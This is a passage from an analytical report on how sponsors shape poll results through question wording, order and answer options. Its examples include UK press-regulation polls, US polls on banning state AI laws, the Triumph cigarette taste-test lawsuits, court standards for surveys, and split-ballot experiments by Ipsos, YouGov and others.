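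Kellner says the two proposals for a law amount in practice to the same thing, because only MPs can pass a law. This is not quite right, because Parliament can create a body by law and leave it to write its own rules. Many people who chose the Trust's option may have had that in mind. HuffPost UK's *Leveson, Public Opinion and Some Unvarnished Facts* supports this reading with YouGov's first survey after the Leveson report, in which 52% thought MPs should not have a say in regulating the press and 31% disagreed. People could therefore support a regulator set up by law and oppose rules agreed by MPs without contradicting themselves. A politician who quoted either figure alone would still have misled people about how much the public wanted.

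Some of the opinions were certainly based on little information. Inforrm's *Opinion poll, overwhelming support for independent press regulation* (2012) also reports that in the Trust's poll, 60% said the government should implement Leveson's recommendations and 6% said it should not. Leveson had not yet published them. People in Kalton and Schuman's account similarly gave opinions on proposed laws they had never heard of, although the people in this poll may simply have trusted the judge.

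Kellner defended his company on BBC Radio 4's *More or Less* (2012). He said that YouGov could veto a client's questions and often refused to ask them. He thought there was no neutral question, because the two sides were arguing about how to describe the issue, so it was fair to test both descriptions. YouGov also put the full results on its website, where people could see which ones *The Sun* had left out. According to Press Gazette's *Sun poll finds that most Britons do not want MPs to police* (2012), *The Sun* did not print the finding that 63% of people did not trust newspapers to set up a fair system of regulation.

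This is a reasonable defence of the pollster, but few readers of *The Sun* would have looked up the tables. Kellner also argued that wording matters when people have not followed a debate closely, but matters little on subjects they feel strongly about, such as capital punishment. This argument fits Zaller and Feldman's account of how people arrive at answers, but he gave no figures for it.

Counting the polls on each side does not solve the problem either. Inforrm (2013), a blog on media law, reported in July that twelve of fourteen polls had gone against the newspapers' position. Its list includes polls commissioned by campaigners for regulation, by *The Sun* and by the Free Speech Network, which opposed new laws. Either side could have changed the count by paying for more polls, even if public opinion had stayed the same.

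### Should federal law override state AI laws?

The dispute over AI regulation moved to Washington in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected that provision by 99 votes to 1, but in November congressional leaders considered adding a similar one to the annual defence bill. Two polls from the same week that month gave opposite results.

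TechNet, an association of technology executives, published a *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in which Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November whether they preferred "a single national development policy" for AI or "50 individual states" with their own policies. The national policy won by 71% to 29%. The progressive group Demand Progress published *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24–25 November. In that poll, 52% said that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, and 35% said that they should not.

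TechNet's two-option question did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so voters had to choose one of the options "even if neither is exactly right". On AI policy questions that did offer it, 11% to 22% of the same voters chose it. Before choosing between the two options, the voters had answered questions about China winning the AI race and about whether a national standard was important for keeping America competitive.

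The pollster then asked them a dozen more questions, most of them arguments against state laws, and had them choose again. Only one sentence made the case for the states, saying that federal regulation was too slow and that states should lead. The second time, 75% chose the national policy. That was a gain of only four points after so many arguments, so the wording of the choice itself probably produced most of the majority.

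TechNet also dropped the word "national" when it reported another result. Sixty-eight percent of voters agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet wrote in its summary that they should not set "security standards", which is a much broader claim.

The Demand Progress questionnaire leaned the other way. It first asked whether people trusted technology companies to put enough priority on safety (70% did not) and whether they had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). It then described a bill that would "prevent states from passing their own laws". Among Democrats, 57% wanted states to be allowed their own laws. In a later question they learned that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and 70% then said that Democratic leaders should oppose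 it. The two questions are not identical, but naming the bill's backers probably increased opposition.

Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet, a New Poll Finds* led with the question that named Trump, and added that 79% of independent voters also wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill. But according to the questionnaire, the pollster asked that question only of people who called themselves Democrats. The 79% must describe those Democrats whom the pollster also classed as independents, probably fewer than 150 people. When independents in general answered the earlier question, 54% wanted states to be allowed their own laws.

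Other opponents of the ban used shorter questions. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, had YouGov ask voters in June 2025 about legislation that would "block states from regulating AI for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) printed the wording in full. In that survey 55% were opposed, 18% were in favour and 27% were not sure. In November, the institute's *Poll* asked about adding such a provision to "a military spending bill", and 57% were opposed. "Block" is an unattractive word, but it accurately describes what the provision would have done. The question left out the argument of the provision's supporters that companies should not have to follow many different sets of rules.

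TechNet's poll asked voters to choose between a national policy and fifty state policies, but the ban that the House had passed did not include a national policy. James Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected that the ban would have stopped the states without putting any federal protections in their place. His group's own poll was not neutral either. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59% opposed the provision when asked about it directly, but 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The same sample gave both answers, so differences between samples cannot explain the 22-point gap. It is easy to agree with a statement, and more people will agree that states should be free to act than will oppose a particular bill.

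In 2026 the argument turned to a federal law that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were negotiating. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled their constituents in May. Its *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and that 63% in Trahan's district opposed weakening such laws. Polling ended on 20 May, and Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) is dated 4 June, so voters could not have read the draft and had only the pollster's description to go on.

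Much of the disagreement between these polls disappears when people have a third option. In Demand Progress's poll, 53% preferred a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% preferred a single national standard that states could not exceed. Only 1,529 people answered that question, about two-thirds of those who started. In the poll for Common Sense Media, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Even in TechNet's survey, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

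Surveys by organisations that were not campaigning on the issue support the same conclusion. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 51% thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility and 39% thought the same of state governments. Respondents could give both answers.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 people from a panel designed to represent all American adults whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. In the survey, conducted in February and March 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. TechNet's poll required every voter to state a preference. TechNet could fairly cite the Annenberg result as support for a national policy, but someone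 can want the federal government to lead without wanting states forbidden to act.

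## Commissioned market research: advertising claims and court records

Most of the groups that polled on SB 1047 and on the federal ban released their questions, but a company that cites a survey in an advertisement often prints little more than one percentage. If a competitor sues, the judge may see the questionnaire and the full results, and hear from the expert who approved the test. Lawsuits have also made many of the tobacco companies' internal papers public.

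### A taste test that both brands could have won

In 1980 the cigarette maker Lorillard was trying to establish a new brand, Triumph, which had 0.5% of the American market. Triumph contained 3 mg of tar, compared with 8 mg in Philip Morris's Merit, the country's best-selling low-tar cigarette. Lorillard paid a research firm to compare Triumph with Merit and several other brands, then spent heavily advertising the results. It called Triumph the "National Taste Test Winner" and claimed that "an amazing 60%" of smokers thought it tasted as good as or better than Merit. Philip Morris sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over false descriptions of goods.

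Philip Morris accepted Lorillard's figures for the purposes of the hearing but objected to how Lorillard had used them. Judge Sweet (1980) set out the answers to the question about taste in *Philip Morris Inc. v. Loew's Theatres, Inc*. Lorillard had added the ties to its own score, and Philip Morris could have added them to its own instead.

| | Triumph | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes better | 36% | 40% |
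| About the same | 24% | 24% |
| "As good or better" | 60% | 64% |

The bottom row adds up to 124% because it counts the ties twice. By this method, a brand can claim a majority whenever fewer than half of the tasters prefer its rival, however few prefer the brand itself. With the same number of ties, Triumph could have lost by 49% to 27%, and Lorillard could still have advertised 51%. The percentage a brand can claim also rises as the products become harder to tell apart. If 80% of tasters noticed no difference and the rest split evenly, each brand could claim 90%.

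Lorillard offered its readers a booklet about the test, which noted that the 60% was significantly larger than the share who thought Merit tasted better. That comparison added the ties to Triumph's supporters and set them against Merit's supporters alone. Lorillard's two booklets covered eight comparisons. For the seven in which Triumph came out ahead on taste, the commentary gave both brands' percentages. For the comparison with Merit, which Triumph lost, it mentioned only that the difference was not statistically significant. That was true, since 325 smokers had compared the two brands and Merit's four-point lead amounted to 13 people, so the fair conclusion was that neither brand had won.

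Lorillard's best argument came from John O'Toole, president of an advertising agency. He testified that people expect a cigarette with less tar to have less taste, so a low-tar brand that smokers judge just as good has won. Sweet replied that advertising people might understand the claim that way, but the public did not. He relied on a survey that Philip Morris had carried out in a single weekend. Asked an open question, 37% of respondents took the ad to mean that Triumph tasted better, which was the most common answer.

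Sweet ordered Lorillard to stop using "National Taste Test Winner" and the "as good or better" claim against Merit and Marlboro Lights. His order was a preliminary injunction, which applies until a trial, so he had decided only that Philip Morris would probably win. He accepted that the 60% figure was accurate but found it misleading because Lorillard had left out the 64% figure. Philip Morris had used a similar phrase in its own Merit advertisements, but Lorillard gave him no evidence that those advertisements had misrepresented a survey.

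### What the smokers knew when they chose

Sweet let Lorillard keep one advertising claim, that more smokers chose Triumph than Merit in "overall product preference". Philip Morris had objected that interviewers told smokers the tar levels before asking which cigarette they preferred, but it had too little evidence that this affected the answers. Within a month, another competitor, R. J. Reynolds, presented evidence that it did.

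Sweet (1980) describes the procedure in *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Loews Theatres, Inc*. Interviewers in 25 shopping centres gave each smoker a Triumph and one rival cigarette, both with the brand hidden, and varied which came first. The smoker drank some water between cigarettes. The interviewer then stated the tar level of each and asked which the smoker would prefer, "taking this into consideration". Triumph beat Reynolds's Winston Lights, which had 14 mg of tar, by 66% to 29%.

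Reynolds ran two more versions of the test. In one, interviewers did not mention tar, and in the other they swapped the tar figures, so smokers believed Winston Lights had 3 mg.

| What interviewers told smokers | Triumph | Winston Lights |
|---|---|---|
| True tar levels (Lorillard's test) | 66% | 29% |
| Nothing about tar (Reynolds) | 40% | 54% |
| Tar levels swapped (Reynolds) | 26% | 70% |

Swapping the figures almost exactly reversed the result. About two-thirds of smokers chose whichever cigarette they believed had 3 mg, so smoking the two had little effect on their answer. Reynolds had an obvious interest in the outcome, but a 40-point swing is too large for chance to plausibly explain, even if each of Reynolds's versions had included only a hundred smokers.

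Sweet concluded that the question had measured a preference for low tar, and that "overall preference" was a deceptive name for it. Lorillard had a better case here than on taste, because the stated tar levels were accurate and smokers care about them. A smoker who knowingly accepts worse taste for less tar does prefer that cigarette. But Lorillard's ads also invited smokers to "taste why we named it Triumph", and in Lorillard's own survey of 1,900 smokers, 27% mentioned taste when asked how Triumph beat Winston Lights.

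The interviewers also asked questions about taste that Lorillard left out of its booklet. Triumph did poorly on two of them, about the amount of taste and how satisfying it was. On the one taste question that Lorillard published, Triumph beat Winston Lights by 52% to 34%. Interviewers asked that question straight after the one about preference, and smokers who had just chosen Triumph may have been reluctant to say it tasted worse. Nobody tested this explanation, but the effect would resemble the one in the Cold War experiment about communist reporters.

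A marketing professor had helped design the study, and Lorillard printed his letters certifying that it followed accepted practice and that the booklets stated the results accurately. The letters did not mention that the booklets were incomplete. Sweet barred Lorillard from using the phrase "overall preference", mentioning taste, or presenting percentages from shoppers in suburban malls as national figures. As far as he could discover, no court had previously stopped a comparative advertisement because of the survey method behind it.

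### Results built into the answer list or the premise

Lorillard got its result by giving smokers information just before they answered. A list of possible answers can have a similar effect. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1981, the shampoo company Vidal Sassoon challenged a Bristol-Myers commercial describing tests with more than 900 women. Each woman had tried one shampoo, but Vidal Sassoon argued that the commercial implied each had compared several. Vidal Sassoon's survey showed people the commercial and asked how many "different brands" each woman had tried. The choices were one, two, three, four, and five or more, and 95% of those who answered chose two or more.

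Diamond, Kugler and Druckman's *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (2025) uses this case to show how a list can suggest an answer. Four of the five options were greater than one, so respondents choosing at random would have supported Vidal Sassoon's claim 80% of the time. They also object to the word "different", which implies more than one brand even without a list. Vidal Sassoon's survey never asked people to answer in their own words, so we cannot tell how many got that message from the commercial. The biased question helped the company complaining about deception, not the advertiser as in the Triumph case.

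Sponsors can also put the suggestion into a question's premise. Australian polls about a tax on alcopops (sweet ready-mixed alcoholic drinks) produced both high support and high opposition, a contrast that *A review of public opinion towards alcohol controls in Australia* traces to the wording. Support was high when a question raised the possibility of using the money to prevent illnesses such as cancer. Opposition was about as high when other questions mentioned that some people opposed the tax and set it against a "wider and more comprehensive" policy on binge drinking, without explaining that policy. Respondents had little reason to prefer a narrow measure to a comprehensive one, and no way of knowing whether the better policy existed. The polls differed in other ways too, so the premises may not account for the whole gap.

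### What judges ask of a survey

US courts once doubted whether they should admit surveys, because the people questioned do not testify. The Federal Rules of Evidence settled this by directing judges to consider whether the method is sound. Diamond and colleagues wrote a guide to help judges assess this, as a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025). Because each party usually pays for its own survey, they expect the judge and the opposing side to examine the questions, the answers and how the expert chose respondents. Most of the guide's examples come from trademark and advertising disputes, in which a company has to prove what consumers believe.

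A survey must not suggest its own answer. In *American Home Products v. Johnson & Johnson* (1987), a dispute about painkillers, the survey asked roughly whether aspirin and ibuprofen were the same, about the same, somewhat different or very different in their likelihood of causing stomach ulcers. The court found the question leading, mainly because the choices implied that respondents had learned something about how the risks compared. People who had learned nothing about ulcers could choose "none of the above", but that does not clearly mean "I don't know".

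A court had accepted a somewhat similar question in 1980, which asked whether, "based only on what the commercial said", one brand contained more pain reliever than the respondent's usual brand, the same amount or less. That question also assumed that the commercial had given viewers a basis for an answer, although it limited the answer to the commercial's words. Judges evidently have some discretion in deciding when a question is suggestive.

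The second requirement is to deal with people who have no opinion but answer anyway, like those who judged proposed laws they had never heard of. Diamond and colleagues describe two kinds of filter that reduce this guessing. A full filter first asks respondents whether they have an opinion and puts the question only to those who do. A quasi-filter includes "don't know" among the answers. Full filters tend to underestimate the number of opinions because they can discourage people who do have a view, while questions with no filter tend to overestimate it.

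A survey needs a control group to show that an advertisement caused a belief. One group sees the disputed commercial, and the other sees it without the disputed claim. This is a split-ballot experiment in which the commercial varies instead of the question. If 40% of the first group and 8% of the second believe the claim, including the claim accounts for about 32 points. Subtracting the control group's answers removes the effects of guesses, earlier beliefs and the general pull of a leading question. It cannot remove every effect of the wording, because a leading question might draw attention to a hint in the disputed commercial that viewers would otherwise have missed.

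Judges now take control groups seriously. In 2021 a federal court in Colorado excluded a survey because it claimed to show cause and effect without one. Older cases might have gone differently under this standard. Sweet does not mention a control group in Philip Morris's weekend survey in his opinion on Merit, and some of the 37% may have expected any cigarette advertisement to claim a better taste.

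Finally, neither respondents nor interviewers should know who is paying for a survey or what it is meant to prove. Respondents may adjust their answers to suit the sponsor, and interviewers may unintentionally reveal the answer they expect. According to the guide, lawyers may help write the questions but should have no part in the interviews or in counting and interpreting the answers. Because this safeguard depends on the questioner not knowing which answer the employer wants, it would be hard to apply to a machine that, like the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example, both asks the question and collects the reward.

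Survey answers may be interpreted with bias even when a neutral person asks the questions. In a 1982 case, Coca-Cola's expert reported that 43% of respondents thought a Tropicana commercial portrayed its orange juice as fresh-squeezed. The respondents had answered in their own words, and the expert had sorted their replies into categories. The judge recounted the replies and found that no more than 15% of respondents thought so. He could do this because the court had the original answers, which readers of an advertisement or a press release seldom get.

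Judges know less about how a party arrived at its questions. Federal rules limit what the other side can learn about conversations between lawyers and their expert witnesses. A party can also hire a second expert, who will not testify, to test questions on a small group. Its lawyers can then use the results to advise the expert who will testify. Some legal commentators think the lawyers must disclose these pilot tests. Diamond and colleagues would welcome more pilot testing because it shows which questions people misunderstand, but it could also show which wording produces the answer most useful to the party.

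Pilots usually have between 25 and 75 people. With 50 people for each of two wordings, only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more would clearly stand out from chance, so a small pilot would miss most slight biases. The guide argues that the judge can assess a question on its merits, whoever suggested it. That is a sensible rule for a court, but it would not reveal whether a party had tried five reasonable wordings and kept the one it liked best.

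### Surveys that nobody sues over

We can't tell from court cases how often commercial surveys mislead, because competitors choose which ones to challenge. They tend to sue when a claim is public, threatens their sales and looks vulnerable. In the cigarette cases, one percent of the market was worth about $100 million in sales, and the Reynolds hearing alone involved twelve consumer surveys. A small company facing the same sort of claim might not have been able to afford one survey. Polls about legislation face no similar check, because the Lanham Act concerns commerce. It gave supporters of SB 1047 no comparable way to challenge the Chamber of Commerce's poll in court.

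The possibility of a lawsuit can affect a survey that never reaches court. In 1976 Philip Morris tested Merit in an important European market and planned to use the results in advertising. According to *bringing merit to europe*, the results had to be impressive, but the test also had to withstand an attack in court. The company therefore let smokers see the brands, which cigarette testers usually hid. Merit's results were disappointing. Philip Morris had given up some control over the result to have a test it could defend. This account comes from the market research trade and has no independent confirmation.

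The internal documents also show that in March 1997 Philip Morris hired the polling firm Roper Starch to interview 2,000 adults about laws that would make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that 74% of smokers and 73% of non-smokers supported disclosure. Support fell to 46% and 42% for a right to know the exact amount of each ingredient, and to 35% and 32% for a right to know the formulas of particular brands. Yet 68% of each group said they wanted to know the exact formula of tobacco products. A sponsor could have used the same survey to argue that the public cared a great deal about brand formulas or that it cared little.

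Roper Starch also asked which arguments against the laws were strongest, so the survey was a message test about a policy. The survey found that far fewer people wanted more regulation of food labels than of tobacco. A communications firm working for Philip Morris later warned in a "fact sheet" that ingredient laws could affect Big Macs. *Hiding in the Shadows* suggests that the poll may have inspired this argument, which is plausible but not proved. If so, any influence the poll had on policy came through the fact sheet, whose readers had no reason to suspect that a pollster had helped to choose the argument.

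The industry also avoided questions whose answers might hurt it. Public relations consultants suggested that the Tobacco Institute, the American cigarette makers' trade association, study how children saw smoking. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a review of the industry's political activity, reports that the Institute declined because it doubted that the studies would produce the results it wanted. This is stronger evidence of intent than anything in the Triumph case, where Lorillard could argue that it had followed ordinary advertising practice.

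A missing question is harder to interpret when no internal document explains it. Philip Morris USA paid for a large 2009 littering survey by the non-profit group Keep America Beautiful. *Cigarette Litter* points out that the telephone interviews did not cover what people knew about the toxicity of cigarette waste or whether smokers were dependent on cigarettes, although both might affect littering. Its explanation is that the industry did not want to draw attention to either subject. That may be right, but the survey's designers could also have left the questions out to save time.

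## Experiments on question wording, order and response options

Researchers have run split-ballot experiments since the 1940s. Unlike rival polls such as those on SB 1047, these experiments can sometimes show the effect of a single phrase, and their results give a rough idea of how far a questioner can move an answer.

### Sir Humphrey's questions

In an episode of the 1980s BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the senior civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby shows a colleague how a poll can produce whatever result its sponsor wants. One series of questions leads the colleague to support bringing back national service (compulsory military service), and another leads him to oppose it. In February 2024, the polling company Ipsos put the questions to 2,158 British adults aged 16 to 75 online, with half answering each series (Ipsos, *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*). Ipsos' *Yes,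 Prime Minister* (2024) gives the full results, and Brody's *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) prints the two series together.

| | Series leading towards support | Series leading towards opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Worried about young people without jobs? 52% yes | Worried about the danger of war? 63% yes |
| Question 2 | Worried about rising teenage crime? 81% yes | Worried about the growth of armaments? 73% yes |
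| Question 3 | Is there a lack of discipline in comprehensive schools? 72% yes | Is it dangerous to give young people guns and teach them to kill? 79% yes |
| Question 4 | Would young people welcome some authority and leadership? 59% yes | Is it wrong to make people take up arms against their will? 79% yes |
| Final question | Would you be in favour of reintroducing national service? 45% yes, 38% no | Would you oppose its reintroduction? 48% yes, 34% no |

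Support for national service was 11 points higher after the questions about crime and discipline, and opposition was 10 points lower. With 1,079 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. A sponsor on either side could have published the poll that favored it and claimed to be winning.

The experiment can't show that the four lead-in questions caused the gap, because Ipsos, following the script, also reversed the final question. Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to a pollster, would raise support when the question is about being in favour and opposition when it is about being opposed. Suppose that 40% of people favoured national service, 43% opposed it, and five in every hundred said yes when they would otherwise have said no. The two versions would then produce 45% to 38% in favour and 48% to 35% against, almost exactly what Ipsos found, even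 if the lead-in questions had no effect.

The lead-in questions probably had some effect, since other experiments show that earlier questions can change later answers. To find out how much, Ipsos would have needed four groups, one for each pairing of a lead-in series with a form of the final question. It would also have needed a group that heard no lead-in questions, to show which series changed answers more. Brody also raises a smaller problem, that someone who does not oppose national service does not necessarily favour it.

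Respondents' age mattered more than which questionnaire they received. Even after the questions designed to produce support, only 30% of people aged 18 to 24 favoured national service, compared with 54% of those over 55. This 24-point gap is about twice the gap between the two questionnaires.

### Changing the words

An experiment can isolate the effect of wording better by asking each person a single question. YouGov did this in 2023 with the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that some British politicians wanted to leave. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. One asked whether they agreed or disagreed that Britain should leave so that it could better control who enters the country, a statement copied from a poll then circulating on social media. Another asked whether they agreed or disagreed that Britain should remain so that everyone could enjoy legal protection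 of their rights. The third asked whether Britain should withdraw or stay.

| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, to control who enters | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Remain, to protect rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |

YouGov subtracts the share for staying from the share for leaving and reports a 37-point swing between the two slanted versions. This method double-counts anyone who changes sides. The share who wanted to leave varied by 18 points at most, and the share who wanted to stay by 20. Leaving was not ahead in any version, although the contest looked close in one.

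The slanted versions seem to have mostly swayed people who had no answer ready. The argument about human rights raised support for staying by 13 points compared with the neutral question, and the share who gave neither answer fell by about the same amount. Support for leaving was 20% or 21% in either case. The argument about border control raised support for leaving, while the share who gave neither answer fell by 11 points and support for staying fell by seven. These are net changes between separate groups of people, so some individuals may have moved in other directions.

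Unlike the neutral version, the slanted ones gave a reason and used an agree-or-disagree format. YouGov tested the format separately, in a different survey about the war in Ukraine. Asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukrainians, 22% of one group said yes. A second group was asked whether they agreed or disagreed, and 24% agreed, a difference that chance could easily explain. A third group chose between too little, too much and about the right amount, and 17% said too little. YouGov attributes the drop of five to seven points to acquiescence. That is probably part of the explanation, but the third version also offered "about the right amount", a respectable alternative that the other two did not mention.

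Changing a single word often makes little difference. YouGov reports that another polling firm tested the word "illegally" in a question about the government's plan to remove migrants who cross the English Channel in small boats and ban them from returning. The firm found that including the word made little or no difference to support for the plan. Small boats were already a familiar political issue, so the question probably reminded people of the argument about illegality with or without the word.

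YouGov then tested a larger change by randomly assigning 2,155 people to one of three questions. When the question used the government's language, with "migrants" arriving "illegally on small boats", 53% supported removal and 30% opposed it. When it described "refugees" arriving "by sea", 48% supported removal and 32% opposed it. With roughly 720 people in each group, a gap of about five points or more would occur by chance one time in twenty, although YouGov's own test puts the gap just beyond that threshold. Even with several words changed at once, more people still supported removal than opposed it.

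Beside these results, Rugg's 21-point gap between "forbid" and "not allow" looks unusual, and the one-point gap of 1989 looks more typical.

### Changing the order

Gallup ran an early experiment on question order in 1947, when it asked Americans whether unions and businesses should be allowed to contribute money to political campaigns. Support for union contributions was 23% when the question about unions came first and 16% when it came second. Support for business contributions was 14% when the question about businesses came first and 24% when it came second. The usual explanation is that people want to be fair, as in the experiment about communist reporters a year later.

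Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, argued that this explanation requires people to believe in treating the two groups alike, to like one more than the other, and not to think about fairness until they hear the second question. The researchers repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people preferred union contributions, support for business contributions rose by four to six points when the union question came first. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people were about equally willing to let either group contribute, the order changed the answers by less than three points, which could have been chance.

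The Journalist's Resource describes a related result, in which people were less likely to support affirmative action programmes for women if they had first answered a question about programmes for racial minorities. A sponsor could lower reported support for the women's programmes by asking about racial minorities first, or keep it higher by leaving that question out.

Stark and colleagues also repeated a 1979 experiment that asked whether a married woman who does not want more children should be able to have a legal abortion. In the original, support was 61% when that question came first and 48% when it followed a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. The original sample had only 293 people, but the repeat used 14 samples from 12 countries, with 25,640 people. In 12 of the 14 samples, support fell by more than chance could plausibly explain. These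 drops ranged from three points in Sweden to 21 in one of two German samples, where support went from 78% to 57%. Support fell by ten points in one American sample and by five and a half in another, though the smaller drop might have been chance. Support did not fall in Japan.

Reversing the order changed answers about abortion for a serious defect by less than four points in every sample. Most people in most of these countries accepted abortion in that case, usually by a wide margin, and evidently did not reconsider after hearing about a couple who wanted no more children.

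Nobody has a good explanation for the abortion effect, though a questioner could exploit it without knowing its cause. One theory is that people who have already answered about a defect assume that the other question must concern healthy pregnancies. But in an earlier study, none of the people who explained their answers about the married woman mentioned defects. Another theory is that a compelling reason makes a less compelling one look weak. Both theories require people to think a defect is a much better reason than the other one, yet the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people did not think so.

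Order can also affect opinions about famous people. *A Quantum Question Order Model* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 in which 1,002 Americans said whether President Bill Clinton and Vice-President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of them answered about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. Clinton scored 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore scored 68% first and 60% second. Both men therefore scored seven or eight points higher when the interviewer began with Gore, and Gore's lead was similar in both groups, at 10 points when Clinton came first and 11 when Gore did. The usual summary, that Gore's lead shrank from 18 points to three, compares the men's scores in the same position, which come from different groups of respondents. With about 500 people in each group, the seven- and eight-point shifts are slightly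 larger than chance would usually produce.

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, by Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), draws on 70 American national surveys that varied the order of two questions. Of these, 66 came from Pew Research Center between 2001 and 2011 and four from Gallup, and each had between 651 and 3,006 participants. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, by Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), lists the questions. In 26 of the Pew surveys, people said whether they approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In another 15, they rated the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The collection therefore contains far more evidence about these two pairs of questions than about American opinion in general.

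The pair about the president shows how an ordinary question can have a political effect. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they had just judged George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% when that question did not come first. Neither question is slanted, and a pollster might put them in that order without considering how it would affect the answers.

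Wang and colleagues gathered the surveys to test a theory that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but is not about physics in the brain. The theory predicts that reversing two questions will not change the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other. According to Inside Science, the prediction held in every survey that put the two questions back to back, but not in one that put a third question between them. If the prediction also held in the Gallup poll, about the same number of people trusted only one of the two men in either order, and beginning with Gore must have moved seven or eight people in a hundred, on balance, from trusting neither man to trusting both.

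Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two orders in seven of these surveys. Small effects are still possible. The median experiment they examined had 741 people, so about 370 answered in each order, and a sample that size is often too small to detect a shift of less than seven points.

Pew Research Center also says that some of the questions it asks in random order show no order effect. It describes a survey that did show one, in which people weighed cutting the budget deficit against three other aims. More people preferred to protect Social Security and Medicare benefits when that question came later (72%), though protecting those benefits ranked highest in every order. Pew did not report a change since its previous survey because it could not tell whether the difference came from a shift in opinion or from the question order.

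### Changing the options, and getting people to read

YouGov's third question about small boats asked whether officials should remove those who arrived and block them from returning, or process them at once and assess their asylum claims as quickly as possible. Removal was chosen by 37%, which was 16 points below support for the government's wording and 11 below support for the version about refugees. About as many people chose quick processing. Adding an alternative reduced support for removal more than changing "migrants" to "refugees" did. Part of the reason is that the alternative was attractive, and that someone who wants claims settled quickly may also want people whose claims fail to be removed. YouGov concludes that the public would accept several ways of dealing with the arrivals, and is careful not to call the government's policy unpopular.

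Response options may also help to explain a claim that young people in Britain want a dictator. In early 2025 newspapers reported a Channel 4 study in which 52% of people aged 13 to 27 agreed that the country would be better off with a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Duffy and Morini (2025), in *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?*, compared this result with surveys that asked almost the same question. In the 2024 British Election Study, 13% of young adults agreed. In the 2022 World Values Survey, 27% thought such a leader was a good way of governing.

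These two academic surveys offered different response options. The British Election Study let people choose "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know", and 30% of the young respondents chose one of these. The World Values Survey had four options, from very good to very bad, with no middle, and only 4% volunteered that they didn't know. Duffy and Morini think this explains why the World Values Survey's figure was twice as high. But when another pollster put the same question and options to a commercial online panel, 61% of people aged 18 to 34 said such a leader would be good. The age range was wider, but that can hardly explain a gap of 34 points. Who the respondents were and how carefully they answered must have mattered more than the options.

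Duffy and Morini suspected that people on cheap online panels read as far as "strong leader", agreed, and paid little attention to the rest. In February 2025 they tested this on about 2,000 people aged 13 to 27, from an online panel probably similar to Channel 4's, and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the statement. Channel 4's wording produced 39% agreement. The same wording with the part about parliament and elections in bold capitals produced 28%. Replacing "strong leader" with "dictator" produced 22%.

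The capitals raised disagreement only from 31% to 34%, but they raised the share who neither agreed nor disagreed from 23% to 32%. Making people notice the end of the sentence apparently left many of them unsure. The word "dictator" had a clearer effect, since 47% disagreed with that version.

The researchers then asked everyone who had agreed further questions. Of those who agreed with Channel 4's wording, 61% said members of parliament should be able to check the leader after all. Only 6% of the people who received the dictator version agreed with it, wanted no checks by parliament and thought the leader could avoid holding elections. Duffy and Morini suggest this may be a fairer figure than 52%.

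It is closer to what most people mean by a dictatorship. But the follow-up questions might have felt like a challenge, as the researchers admit, and each one removed people who were hesitant or careless as well as those who disagreed. A sponsor who wanted a low figure could get one by adding more questions. The answers respondents wrote in their own words are better evidence that many had not meant to reject democracy. Most of them wanted someone who could get things done, and one said they agreed only with the first half of the statement.

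Channel 4's exact wording produced 39% in this experiment, 13 points below the original result and a slightly larger difference than the capitals made. The two surveys used different panels about nine months apart, and some respondents to the second may have seen headlines mocking their generation. Anyone who compared the capitalised version from the original survey with the plain version from this experiment would have attributed 24 points to the capitals instead of 11.

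### When answers move

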